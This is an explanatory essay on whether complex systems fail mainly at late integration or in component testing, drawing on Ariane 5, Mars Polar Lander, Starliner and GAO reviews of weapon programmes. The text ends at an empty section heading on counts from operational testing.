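# Do complex systems fail mainly at late integration or in component testing?

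## What counts as a component, an integration and a failure

Complex systems such as airliners, missiles, microprocessors and large software products consist of many parts, which separate teams and often separate companies design and build. Engineers test the parts one at a time, then join them and test the result. They often find serious problems only after joining the parts, when the schedule leaves little time for repairs. Joining the parts may create problems that no test of a single part could show, or the earlier tests may have been poor. Whether complex systems fail mainly at late integration or in component testing depends a good deal on what counts as a component, an integration and a failure.

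A *fault*, or defect, is a flaw in a requirement, a design, a part or a connection that can cause a failure. A *failure* is an event in which a system does not do what it should. A fault can exist without causing a failure, as when a wrong formula sits for years in software that nobody runs. A *component test* checks one part with the rest of the system absent or simulated. *Integration* is joining parts and testing that they work together, and a *system test* checks the whole assembled system. An *interface* is the point where two parts exchange data, force, power or control. The term also covers the assumptions that each part's designers made about the other part. *Late integration* means that a project joins most of its parts for the first time near the end of development.

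None of these terms refers to a fixed scale. A missile's seeker, the device that finds and tracks the target, is a component to the company that assembles the missile. To the company that makes the seeker, it is a whole system, with its own electronics to integrate and its own system test. A supplier's system test is therefore a component test from its customer's point of view. *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a US Department of Defense policy document, describes testing progressively larger objects, from sub-components through components and sub-systems to the system, and then to "systems-of-systems", in which independent systems work together. A figure for the share of faults "found at integration" means little unless the reader knows which company's integration it refers to.

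### From requirements to use

In a textbook project, engineers first write the requirements, which state what the system must do. They then divide the system into parts, define the interfaces, and design and build each part. Finally, they test the parts, integrate them, test the whole and hand it to the users. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, described the testing stages of this sequence in *A More Constructive Test Approach Is Key to Better Weapon System Outcomes* (2000). Its auditors visited AT&T, Boeing, DuPont, General Electric and Intel, and found that all five wanted a product to reach three levels of maturity: the parts work individually, then together in a controlled setting, then together in a realistic setting.

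The line between component testing and integration is not always sharp. GAO noted that a firm can build a laboratory replica of a system from some real subsystems and simulations of the others, then replace each simulation when the real subsystem is ready. With this approach, component testing gradually becomes integration testing, and there is no specific day when one ends and the other begins.

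Engineers often draw the sequence as a letter V and call it the V-model. The left arm runs down from the requirements to the detail of each part, and the right arm runs back up through tests of growing scope. Each level of design has a matching level of testing. Yozallinas, writing for the consultancy exida, pairs integration tests with the architecture, because the architecture stage defines the interfaces, and pairs unit tests (component tests of the smallest pieces of software) with implementation.

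| Level of design | Matching test | What the testers want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | System test, then trial use | Does the whole do what its users need? |
| Architecture: the parts and their interfaces | Integration test | Do the parts work together? |
| Detailed design and building of each part | Component test | Does the part meet its own specification? |

Around 1982, a Hughes Aircraft team preparing to bid on a US air traffic control system drew an early version of the V-model to show how its tests would expose hidden software defects. German and American engineers developed the model independently later in the decade. It became popular in highly regulated industries because it suits developers who must produce evidence for a regulator, as Anderson (2011) explained to University of Edinburgh students in *Testing in the Lifecycle*.

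Engineers who rely only on the V's matching tests can catch a coding mistake at the bottom almost at once, but they can't catch a mistaken requirement at the top left until they reach the top right, at the end of the project. They can catch some of these mistakes earlier by reviewing designs on paper, building prototypes, or writing the final test plan along with the requirements. Yozallinas points out that writing the test plan this early also helps to make the requirements clear and testable. In *New Models for Test Development*, Marick (1999) argues that most models of software testing are bad because people work out how to develop software and add the testing as an afterthought. He was writing about testing models in general, but his criticism could also apply to the V, since the test levels on its right arm are taken from the development levels on its left.

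Many companies now go through the V repeatedly. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) contrasts the slow, linear approach of many US weapon programmes with leading firms' repeated cycles of design, testing and user feedback. Each cycle has its own integration, so "late" has a clear meaning only in a linear programme. Integration there can come very late. For 79 major defence programmes, the expected time to a first usable capability averaged about 12 years.

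The same levels of testing now apply to AI agents, in which an AI model works with tools, memory and a control loop to act over many steps. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026), a paper from BMW and Amazon Web Services, describes unit tests for an agent's parts, integration tests for their interactions and acceptance tests for the whole as a user meets it. Developers now concentrate on acceptance tests, which give little help in tracing a failure to its cause. For unit and integration tests, the paper replaces the language model with a *mock*, a stand-in with the same interface that returns answers the tester wrote in advance. A mock makes a test repeatable and saves the cost of running the model, but it also builds the tester's assumptions about the model into the test, and those assumptions may be wrong.

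### Developmental and operational testing

Defence programmes also divide tests by purpose. In *developmental testing*, engineers check whether a system meets its specification. The Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation* (2020) lists verifying that products comply with contractual and technical requirements as one purpose of this testing, and calls for a controlled environment when testers check performance against the contract. In *operational testing*, testers check whether the system works for the people who will use it. The Department of Defense's 2024 definition requires typical military users, realistic combat conditions and a system representative of those that will go into service.

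A field radio could pass every developmental test of range, weight and battery life and then fail in operational testing because a soldier in winter gloves cannot turn the knob. The radio would meet its specification, and the fault would be in the specification itself, which has no requirement about gloves.

The distinction between developmental and operational testing does not match the distinction between parts and whole systems. Engineers fly complete aircraft in developmental tests, and the Department of Defense wants operational realism early, even in tests of components, because redesign is still feasible. A system can also fail an operational test because one bolt was too weak. Knowing that a system failed in operational testing therefore isn't enough to tell whether the trouble lay in a part, a connection or the original idea. In GAO's 2025 account, "integrated testing" means that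 developmental and operational testers plan together and share data, not that they test parts joined together.

The split between developmental and operational testing exists mainly in government buying. Contractors and government bodies both run developmental tests, while separate military organisations run operational ones. Congress set up an office in 1983 to oversee the operational tests independently, though its list of programmes fell from 265 to 173 in a single year, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). GAO found in 2000 that commercial firms generally don't make the distinction, partly because they develop the product themselves instead of receiving it under a contract.

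### One fault, four moments

In an invented example, one company makes the height sensor for a delivery drone and another writes the software for its flight computer. In month 3 of the project, the drone's designers issue an interface document that specifies the format of the sensor's message and how often the sensor sends it, but not the unit of height. The sensor company uses feet, while the software company assumes metres.

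Both companies test their part. The sensor company hangs its sensor 100 feet above a floor, and the sensor passes because it reads 100. The software company has no sensor yet, so its testers write a simulated one, which sends metres because they assume the real one will. The software passes too. Neither company has cheated or been lazy, but testing, in an old maxim that Kohl and colleagues repeat, "can only show the presence of errors, not their absence". In month 30 the assembled drone attempts its first landing. The software should slow the descent at 10 metres, but it does so when the sensor reads 10, which is 10 feet, or about 3 metres, and the drone hits the ground hard.

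The designers introduced this fault in month 3, before either part existed.

The earliest date at which someone could have found the mismatch depends on the method. Someone comparing the two companies' specifications could have noticed it in month 6, when both were ready. An engineer who connected a real sensor to a real computer on a bench could have found it in month 12. Testing either part against its own specification would never have revealed it. Project records do not contain the earliest possible date, because it is a judgement about what would have happened if people had acted differently, and careful analysts can disagree about it.

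The test crew found the fault in month 30, and the project paid for it later. The cost has little to do with how large the flaw is. The correction is a single multiplication by 0.3048, but the project also has to replace a broken drone, repeat its tests and absorb the delay. If the factory has already delivered 200 drones, the project has to update all of them. Other programmes may end up paying, as GAO observed in 2000 that the Pentagon often funds corrections to one programme by cutting others.

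If the interface document had included the word "metres" and the sensor company had overlooked it, the drone would have landed just as hard in the same month. But the sensor would have violated its own specification, and a proper test of the sensor alone would have caught the error.

Only the original version is an *interaction fault*, a fault in how parts work together that is present even when each part meets its own specification. Both versions are *escaped faults*, meaning faults that an earlier test could have found but did not. The bench test of sensor and computer together could have found the original fault, and a test of the sensor alone would have been enough to find the altered one. A defect database entry that reads "unit mismatch, flight test, month 30" would fit either version.

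### Four readings of one claim

The claim that complex systems fail mainly at late integration can mean at least four things:

- Engineers find most faults at integration.
- Engineers can find most faults only at integration.
- Most cost growth, the rise of a programme's cost over its approved baseline estimate, occurs at integration.
- The gravest failures come from integration, that is, from the way the parts fit together.

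People slide from one of these to another without noticing, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for the next.

Suppose the drone has 100 faults, including the unit mismatch. Engineers find 60 of them after joining the parts, but 50 of those 60 are bad solder joints and coding slips that the companies would have caught if they had finished their component tests. Engineers then found most of the faults at integration, but at most 10 of the 100 needed integration to be found. Even "needed" is a little strong. The unit mismatch is purely an interaction fault, yet someone could have found it by comparing two documents before any parts were joined. The claim that engineers can find such faults only at integration is therefore defensible if it is about tests, but false if it also covers careful reading.

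Measuring failure by cost can give yet another answer. Suppose the hard landing and its aftermath cost 2 million dollars, while the drone's budget overran by 50 million in all, mostly because the customer had asked for a range that no available battery could supply and the designers had to redo the airframe twice. Integration then produced the most visible failure and 4 per cent of the cost growth. But if the managers admit to the battery problem only after the first flight, the accounts will show nearly the whole overrun in the integration phase, although the decision behind it dates from the first month.

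Severity need not follow the count either. Suppose component tests catch 90 of the 100 faults and leave 10 for integration. If the unit mismatch is the one fault that can make a drone fall on someone, the most serious failure still comes from the interface between two parts. A fault inside a single component can also be serious. The first Pentium processor had a flaw in one of its mathematical functions, which involved no mismatch with the rest of the computer. According to GAO, Intel had to replace more than a million of the chips at a cost of about 500 million dollars.

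There are three competing explanations for why so many failures appear late. The first is that failures arise from interactions between components, which tests of single parts leave out. The second is that most late failures are faults that earlier tests would have caught if project managers had not delayed, skipped or weakened those tests. The third is that early decisions about requirements, technology and budgets cause the failures, and the failed test is only the "canary in the coal mine", as GAO put it in 2025.

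## The view that failures arise between components

Supporters of the view that failures arise from interactions can point to the number of possible combinations of parts. A system of 100 parts needs 100 component tests, but it contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Most of these combinations don't matter, because most parts don't interact. But engineers don't know in advance which ones will matter, and testing each part alone covers none of them. On this view, even perfect component testing misses some faults, including the most serious ones.

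### Perrow and Leveson on accidents without a culprit

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his version of the argument after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where part of the reactor core melted. The individual breakdowns were ordinary. A relief valve stuck open, and workers had left valves on the backup water supply closed. A control-room light showed only that the relief valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They were misled about how much water covered the core, so they cut back the emergency cooling.

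In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that some systems will produce such combinations sooner or later, however good their parts and operators are. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system, not because they are frequent.

Perrow's argument depends on two properties. A system has *interactive complexity* if its parts can affect one another in sequences that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. It has *tight coupling* if there is little slack, so that one event triggers the next before anyone can step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because people have time to sort out the odd things that happen there. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Perrow expected system accidents in nuclear plants, chemical plants and space missions, which have both properties. He also warned that extra safety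 devices can make matters worse, because each device adds new interactions.

Perrow distinguished system accidents, in which several failures interact in a way that nobody anticipated, from accidents in which a part fails and the consequences follow an expected path. He accepted that the second kind is much more common. His theory therefore supports the claim that some serious failures come from the combination of parts, but not that most failures do.

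Perrow's system accidents begin with component failures. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that an accident can also happen when no component has failed. She distinguishes *component-failure accidents*, in which one or more parts stop meeting their specifications, from *component-interaction accidents*, in which every part may meet its specification and the harm comes from what the parts do together.

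Leveson's distinction matters because engineers often try to make a system safe by making each part more reliable. A reliable part does what its specification requires, but that doesn't help if the specification is wrong for the surrounding system. She treats safety as a property of the whole, so nobody can say whether a valve is safe without knowing what plant it belongs to. She wants engineers to work out during design which combinations of actions would be dangerous and rule those out, rather than rely on a bigger test at the end.

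*Four Pillars for Improving the Quality of Safety-Critical Software-Reliant Systems* (Feiler, Goodenough and colleagues, 2013) describes a similar mechanism in software that controls machines. One of its examples of a mismatched assumption is a 16-bit variable too small for the range of values in the physical world, the same kind of mismatch that destroyed the first Ariane 5.

### Ariane 5: a test without the real unit

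The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its maiden flight on 4 June 1996. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the report of the inquiry chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the loss to the connection between the inertial reference system and the on-board computer. The inertial reference system measured the rocket's motion and orientation, and the computer used those measurements to steer the engine nozzles. The rocket carried two inertial units with identical hardware and software, one active and one in reserve. Their design was almost the same as on the older Ariane 4.

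The units' software included a function that aligned the sensors before launch. On Ariane 4, this function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so crews could restart a countdown quickly after a late hold. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need it, but the project kept it for commonality with Ariane 4.

One calculation in this function converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The number stayed safely below the limit on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the number exceeded the limit about 37 seconds after the ignition command. The reserve unit's processor shut down, as its specification required after any such error, and the active unit did the same less than a tenth of a second later. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the on-board computer treated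 as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles sharply to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and aerodynamic forces broke up the rocket.

The inertial units' designers had made two assumptions that did not hold on Ariane 5. They had identified seven variables that might overflow, but protected only four because they thought the other three could not get that high. They had also assumed that errors would come from random hardware faults, which would leave the second unit working, whereas a software error affects both units.

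The supplier rigorously tested the inertial units under environmental conditions harsher than Ariane 5 was expected to impose. But nobody tested them with an Ariane 5 countdown and trajectory, because the project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the units' specification. Engineers also simulated many complete flights with much of the real equipment, but they used software models of the inertial units.

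The project had planned to include the real units but dropped the plan in 1992. Its engineers considered the units already fully qualified, and they doubted that the test electronics could produce precise enough signals. Lions and his board accepted these arguments as technically valid, but thought that a less precise simulation with the real units would have been better. If the project had included them, it could have detected the fault.

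The full simulation would have exposed the fault, but so would a test of a single component, according to Lions. An engineer could have put one inertial unit on a turntable and fed it simulated acceleration signals from the predicted Ariane 5 flight.

### Mars Polar Lander: a test that nobody repeated

Contact with the Mars Polar Lander ended as planned just before it entered the Martian atmosphere on 3 December 1999, and NASA never regained it. The lander sent no data during its descent because the project had decided not to spend money on equipment that did not help it land. The Special Review Board of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission for NASA, therefore relied on design documents and tests in its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000). The board had "little doubt" that the descent engines had shut down too early, but it could not rule out other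 causes.

Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The legs unfolded about 1,500 metres above the surface, and the jolt could make a sensor give a false signal for 5 to 33 milliseconds. The software read the sensors every 10 milliseconds and recorded a touchdown after two positive readings in a row. It was not supposed to act on a touchdown until the lander was 40 metres above the surface. By then the sensors would have been reading correctly again, but the code did not clear the false touchdown record, so the software would have cut the engines at once. The lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second, or 50 miles per hour.

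The people who worked on the legs and those who wrote the software did not share what they knew. The systems engineers had required that the software not use the sensor data until the lander was close to the ground, partly to guard against brief false signals. Their requirement did not mention those signals, and the engineers who wrote the detailed software requirements omitted it. A test of the legs on 16 June 1997 showed the false signals. Two weeks later, reviewers went through the touchdown code without the engineer responsible for the sensors.

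The testers checked what happened if a sensor was stuck permanently on, and the software correctly ignored it. They did not try a brief false signal. In June 1998, technicians unfolded the legs on the actual spacecraft with the flight software running, which could have revealed the problem. But a mistake in a drawing had led to faulty wiring, so no signals reached the software. The technicians corrected the wiring and pushed on the footpads to check it, but they did not unfold the legs again.

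Thomas Young, who led a separate NASA review, blamed "inadequate software design and systems tests", as Spaceflight Now reported. Engineers found the fault by chance while testing the next lander. One of them pressed a touchdown button too early and released it, and the software later commanded the engines to shut down.

A component test could have caught this fault too. Testers could have fed the software a 20-millisecond signal, without the legs or the spacecraft, and checked its response at a simulated altitude of 40 metres. They could also have found the fault by analysis. Before the landing, a team of more than 50 senior experts listed a premature touchdown signal as a possible cause of failure. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, reassured them by describing the software's design and testing.

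### Starliner: a test that ended too soon

Boeing's Starliner capsule was supposed to dock with the International Space Station in December 2019, on its first orbital test flight, which carried no crew. Boeing intended the capsule to set its clock from the Atlas V rocket during the terminal count, the final phase of the countdown. But the software lacked the requirement to wait for that phase, as Boeing's programme manager, John Mulholland, explained in a SpaceNews report. The capsule read the rocket's clock before the rocket had set the correct time, so its own clock was wrong by 11 hours. After separating from the rocket, the capsule failed to fire its thrusters on schedule and used so much fuel that it could not reach the station, though it landed safely two days later.

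Unlike the Ariane 5 engineers, Boeing had joined the relevant parts before the flight. It sent electronics loaded with the flight software to Denver, where the rocket's manufacturer, United Launch Alliance, helped test the capsule and rocket together. The joint simulation stopped at separation, and Boeing tested the later phases in separate "chunks". According to Aerospace America, Mulholland told reporters that the engineers would have seen the missed burn if they had kept the simulation running through the time scheduled for it. He denied that the team had consciously taken shortcuts. A wrong clock does no visible harm until something depends on it, so the testers needed to run the joined parts long enough to reach that point.

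While Starliner was in orbit, engineers searched its software for similar problems and found another fault. It affected the thrusters of the service module, which the capsule discards before re-entry, and could have pushed the module into the capsule. Paul Hill, a member of NASA's safety panel, spoke of "the potential for a catastrophic spacecraft failure", as The Space Review reported. The engineers corrected the code before the capsule returned.

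The official investigators treated both faults as detectable, not as unforeseeable products of complexity. NASA reported in *Boeing's Starliner Makes Progress Ahead of Flight Test with Astronauts*, a collection of updates on the programme, that Boeing's tests had missed both faults "despite their detectability". Boeing's quality checks could or should have found them at numerous points. The review team asked for better simulated hardware and longer tests, and NASA planned to re-examine the documents that define the interfaces between Starliner's subsystems.

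### Whether the right inputs would have been enough

In each case, testers could in principle have exposed the fault by testing one part, if they had given it the right input.

| Case | Input that a component test needed | Who already knew about it | Joint test that could have revealed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 | The predicted trajectory of Ariane 5 | The partners who left it out of the specification | Simulated flights with the real inertial units, dropped in 1992 |
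| Mars Polar Lander | A false touchdown signal lasting about 20 milliseconds | Engineers who had tested the legs | Unfolding the legs with the software running, not repeated after the rewiring |
| Starliner's clock | A rocket clock that was not yet correct | Boeing staff who intended the software to wait | A launch simulation that continued through the first burn |

The evidence that a component test would have caught the fault is strongest for Ariane 5, because Lions described such a test and stated that it would have worked. For the Mars Polar Lander, the investigators believed that a test of the software alone would have caught the fault if its requirements had included protection against brief signals. For Starliner's clock, the answer is an inference. A tester could have simulated a rocket clock that was wrong until the terminal count, but one who shared the programmers' assumption would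 have simulated a clock that was always right. The service module fault is harder to judge, though NASA's call for more faithful simulated hardware suggests that a test of the software alone might have missed it.

These cases therefore don't rule out that a test of a part could have found the fault, but they do suggest why the testers missed it. They did not know which input mattered, because that knowledge was in another team's heads or files. When engineers join the real parts, they don't have to think of the dangerous input, because the adjoining part supplies it. The legs of the Mars Polar Lander, for example, would have produced their false signal even if no software tester had heard of it.

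A follower of Leveson could object that "the right inputs" describe the rest of the system, so a component test that uses them is already partly an integration test. The objection is fair about where the faults lay, but weaker about when engineers could have found them. The trajectory, the leg test results and the plan for the clock all existed before flight, and a project can share such information long before it can assemble a rocket.

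### The trouble with learning from accidents

All three cases are famous accidents or near-accidents, which makes them a biased sample. Faults caught in factory tests don't lead to official inquiries. Lions remarked that in a programme as large as Ariane 5, reviewers deal successfully with "literally thousands of problems and potential failures". If component tests remove most faults inside the parts, the faults that reach flight will mostly be of other kinds. That pattern would show that component testing works, but it would be weak evidence about which faults were more common at the start.

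Hindsight is another problem, because after an accident investigators know what to look for and can nearly always name a test that would have prevented it. A project that skipped the same test and had no accident attracts no attention. NASA also lost the two small Deep Space 2 probes that travelled to Mars with the Polar Lander. Their managers had cancelled a test in which a complete, powered probe would have hit the ground at full force. Their loss cannot be confidently counted as an integration failure, because the JPL Special Review Board found four plausible explanations, including that the probes had bounced, and could not choose between them.

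Starliner's later history is also a reason for caution. After the 2019 flight, investigators recommended end-to-end tests with as much flight hardware as possible, according to Engadget's *Probe of failed Boeing Starliner launch finds a long list of problems*. SciTechDaily reported that Boeing and NASA began to rehearse whole missions on the ground and planned to do so before every future flight. The capsule's first flight with astronauts, in 2024, still ran into serious trouble. Independent investigators blamed hardware failures, gaps in qualification (testing that shows equipment can withstand its intended use) and cultural problems, according to Military Aerospace's *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* (2026). End-to-end rehearsals can expose a wrong clock, but they cannot replace adequate hardware tests.

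Defenders of the interaction view can partly answer this objection by saying that their claim is about severity, so the number of harmless defective parts a factory rejects does not bear on it. But to establish the claim, they would need a list of grave failures chosen without regard to the lessons they illustrate, with the causes classified afterwards. The list would have to include accidents like the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, which began with a rubber seal that did not work properly in the cold.

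Cloud providers publish reports on their outages, which come closer to such a list. Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Fail through the Cracks*, read public incident reports from large providers and found that about a fifth of the incidents were caused by a mismatch between separate systems. To learn what the mismatches look like, they also studied developers' bug reports for 120 such failures in widely used open-source programs.

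The largest group of these failures concerned data, where one program wrote something and another interpreted its format or meaning differently. Others concerned configuration, monitoring, or the commands one program uses to control another. In one data failure, the data-processing program Spark rejected negative file lengths, while the storage system beneath it reported a length of −1 for compressed files. Either convention is reasonable on its own. Tang and colleagues also found more mismatches with a simple test, in which they wrote data through one program and read it back through another.

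A fifth is a substantial share for one type of cause, but it is far from a majority. It's also only a rough guide, because providers choose which incidents to describe in public. The 120 bug reports can't give a share at all, since the researchers selected them because they were interaction failures. Cloud services also differ from rockets in that their owners can update one program while the others keep running, so integration never really ends. Counts of interface faults found during development are separate evidence with their own problems.

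### Whether well-run organisations can avoid such accidents

Perrow's critics question whether accidents in such systems are "normal". Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley studied organisations, including US aircraft carriers and air traffic control, that run dangerous technology with very few accidents. These organisations train constantly, have people check one another's work and encourage staff to report their own mistakes. In an emergency, they let the people closest to the problem make decisions, whatever their rank. If such habits work, a complex, tightly coupled system need not have an accident within any period that matters.

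Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, objected in *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999) that Perrow had given no clear way to measure complexity or coupling. An analyst can therefore decide, after a system has failed, that it had both properties. Hopkins later argued that even Three Mile Island was a poor example of Perrow's theory. A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, but the lessons never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. He attributed the accident to an ordinary management failure to pass on a warning.

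In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories against the record of US nuclear weapons and concluded that Perrow's pessimism fitted it better. No accident had ever set off a nuclear explosion, which seemed to support the Berkeley view, but Sagan found a series of close calls and concluded that a good safety record can owe a good deal to luck. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard in Minnesota shot at an intruder on a fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm for sabotage. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to stop them on the runway.

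Leveson and three colleagues disagreed with both camps in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009). They argued that air traffic control is a weak counterexample to Perrow because its designers deliberately kept it loosely coupled by leaving large distances between aircraft. But they also rejected his conclusion that accidents in complex systems are inevitable, since engineers can often change the design to remove the dangerous interaction.

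Of the three cases, the Mars Polar Lander best supports the organisational critics. The project had about half the budget of the previous Mars lander. The JPL Special Review Board found that much of the development staff worked 60 hours a week for long periods, and that many key technical areas had only one person working on them. The board judged that these conditions led to a breakdown in communication between groups. The false signal from the legs crossed an interface between two parts, but it stayed dangerous because two groups of tired engineers did not share what they knew.

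## The view that late failures are faults earlier tests should have caught

The Mars Polar Lander technicians could have unfolded the legs again after correcting the wiring, but they didn't. People who think earlier tests should have caught most late failures consider this typical. They argue that when managers neglect component and subsystem tests, engineers have to find every problem at once in the first test of the whole system. GAO made this case at length in its 2000 report on weapon testing.

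### Late-cycle churn

One company that GAO visited used the phrase "late-cycle churn" for the unplanned time, money and effort spent fixing a serious problem found late in development. GAO listed more than 20 weapons that had gone through it, and concluded that the type of weapon, its complexity and the military service in charge had made no difference. This conclusion counts against the interaction view, which predicts more late problems in more complex systems. But GAO gave no figures to support it, and a list of weapons that had late problems can't show whether simpler weapons have them less often.

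The simplest item on the list was a cargo trailer. In 1993 the Army bought about 6,700 of them without first testing the design, then discovered that they damaged the trucks towing them. The Army could probably have found the problem by test-driving one truck with one trailer attached. Supporters of the interaction view could still claim it as an example, because the problem arose between two vehicles.

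The companies that GAO admired tried to avoid churn by reaching the first two of their three levels of maturity early. They made sure the parts worked alone, and then together in a laboratory, before testing them in realistic conditions. A missile that has reached the second level can still fail in flight, but its engineers will have fewer possible causes to investigate. If they launch it before they know whether the parts work, one bad connector can end the flight, and they will learn almost nothing about the rest of the missile.

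A level of maturity depends on what engineers know, and a test doesn't always add to their knowledge. GAO gave the example of a Boeing flight control component that has to perform ten functions. If a test is meant to demonstrate seven of them, but the component is behind schedule and can perform only four, Boeing still has to prove the other three later. The test takes place on the planned date, but some of the risk moves to a later stage. GAO found that weapon programmes tended to attempt all three levels in one step, near the end.

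### Four weapon programmes

The Theater High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD) system launches missiles to destroy incoming ballistic missiles. The Army planned to develop an early version in just under five years for $2.5 billion. The first flight test, in 1995, covered only the propulsion and some basic functions. Flight tests 2 to 9 all failed because of problems including software errors, short circuits and faulty seeker electronics. The missile hit its target in the 10th and 11th tests. By then the early version had taken more than eight years and cost $4.2 billion, and the Army had dropped its plan to put that version into service.

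GAO's summary lists the seeker among the components the project shipped for flight tests without ground testing, but its fuller account describes some limited tests. The company developing the seeker had no budget for testing the real hardware with its software, so its designers scavenged pieces from around the factory and built something to test. Nobody formally checked the seeker with the other subsystems before it went to the main contractor.

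GAO tied two of the eight failures to specific missed tests. Flight test 4 failed because of faulty software logic that fairly standard pre-flight tests could have found. Flight test 6 failed because the seeker was contaminated, which the seeker's own qualification tests should have revealed. For the other six, GAO relied on the general judgment of expert reviewers, who blamed poor design and manufacture as well as inadequate ground testing. It's fair to conclude that earlier tests would have prevented several of the failures, but GAO did not show that they would have prevented all eight.

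The contractor also found it hard to learn from the failures. The designers had left test instruments off the missile to save weight, and nearly every flight carried a different version of the seeker. One benefit of the delays was that they gave a new seeker time to mature.

The Pentagon wanted to develop and evaluate DarkStar, an unmanned reconnaissance aircraft, in two years for $106 million. It crashed on its second flight. The engineers had not tested its fuel system adequately on the ground, and investigators listed poor computer simulation among the causes. To save money, managers had also decided against an "iron bird", a ground replica of the aircraft's hydraulic and mechanical systems that engineers normally use to check how they work together. The first flight had revealed problems with braking and with how the aircraft flew, but the managers went ahead with the second before resolving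 them. The redesign doubled the cost to $212 million. The Pentagon cancelled the aircraft in 1999, after nearly five years, without finding out whether it was useful to the military.

The Navy's SLAM-ER, a missile that aircraft fire at targets on land, was tested extensively. Its developers ran more than 6,200 tests, including about 3,490 on component and subsystem hardware. Early flights looked promising, but when ordinary Navy crews fired 11 missiles under realistic conditions, only 5 of the firings succeeded.

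Many of the problems, such as poor image resolution and difficulty finding the target, had already led users to reject the original SLAM missile. The test plan did not cover them, although the testers had repeatedly asked the programme manager to investigate. The developers had also made some tests too easy. Their pilots and maintenance crews knew how to work around the missile's quirks, and before one test a ground crew heated the target area to help the heat-sensing seeker. SLAM-ER therefore supports the view that earlier tests could have caught late faults, but it is evidence against the idea that more component tests would have been enough.

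The F-22 fighter counts against the view more directly. It had problems with the integration of its electronic warfare equipment and of its communication, navigation and identification equipment. Testing each subsystem alone might have missed these problems. The estimated development cost rose from $15.3 billion to $20.4 billion, though GAO blamed other technical problems and late wing deliveries as well. But the Air Force had also cut its testing. It completed only 200 of the 1,400 flight hours it had planned before starting production, and it never built a second laboratory that an independent team had recommended for integrating the aircraft's electronics. Earlier testing might have found the integration problems if the parts had been tested together.

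### Why managers put off hard tests

Managers on THAAD, DarkStar and SLAM-ER overruled people who told them to test more. GAO attributed this to the way the Pentagon pays for weapons. A company that decides to develop a product commits to the whole development, so one bad test result doesn't threaten the project. A weapon programme has to compete for funding every year, and it can lose support if a test fails. Until the test, the programme's sponsors can quote the performance they expect. A manager may therefore be better off not knowing whether a key technology works than knowing that it doesn't.

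THAAD's managers cut ground tests to meet an early deployment date for the missile. The programme's support then came to depend on the flight tests. The cuts made failures more likely just as the Pentagon was becoming less willing to tolerate them.

The companies had changed what they counted as a failed test. DuPont used to count a test as a failure if the product fell short of expectations, but by the time of GAO's visit it did so only if the test had produced no useful information. Intel asked the staff who checked its chips, rather than the designers, whether a design was ready for the first prototype. AT&T scheduled its most demanding tests early, a policy it called "break it big early".

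Testers can encourage bad testing too. One programme manager told GAO that his testers insisted on checking requirements the customer had already backed away from, because they could defend such a test under the regulations. The form of contract also matters. GAO's *Increased Focus on Requirements and Oversight Needed to Improve DOD's Acquisition Environment* (2008) pointed out that the Pentagon generally pays its contractors' allowable development costs. The contractors then have little financial reason to prevent problems, since the government pays them to fix most of what goes wrong.

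GAO made three recommendations in 2000. The Pentagon wrote two of them into its policy, including one against waiting until full-system tests to check the lower levels of maturity. GAO recorded that the Pentagon rejected the third, which would have required weapons to demonstrate a specified level of maturity before major approvals. That recommendation was probably the most likely to influence managers' decisions, because untested weapons could no longer have won approval on promises. Levin (2003), a GAO director, still listed the postponement of component and subsystem work into full-system testing as a challenge in slides for the *International Test & Evaluation Summit*.

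### How far GAO's comparison can be trusted

GAO visited five companies with strong reputations and studied four weapons in detail, all of which had run into trouble. It did not choose either group at random. Admired companies and troubled programmes are bound to differ, but some of the differences may have nothing to do with the outcomes. Judging the effect of skipped tests would also require evidence on programmes that skipped them and did well, and on programmes that tested thoroughly and still had trouble late. The companies also withheld some data as commercial secrets, and GAO took much of the evidence for their success from their own officials.

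Company histories are somewhat better evidence, because they compare a firm with itself. After the flaw in the first Pentium, Intel more than tripled its validation staff. It estimated that it now found 95 per cent of all bugs before making a prototype chip. More than 600 outside users tried the later Pentium Pro for five months before its release and found no new bugs. But Intel had also invested in better design tools and training so that its designers would create fewer bugs. Boeing likewise changed its design software at about the same time as it built a laboratory for testing the 777's systems together. These accounts don't show how much of the improvement came from the testing.

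GAO's 2008 study has a similar weakness, since the auditors chose 11 weapons with known quality problems. They found inadequate testing, but also immature designs, defective parts and poor control of manufacturing. One communications satellite entered service 18 months late because a supplier had installed some fasteners incorrectly, and inspectors had to recheck 1,500 fasteners on each of the first three satellites. This was an ordinary fault in the parts, but a skipped test was not obviously to blame.

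### Counts from operational testing

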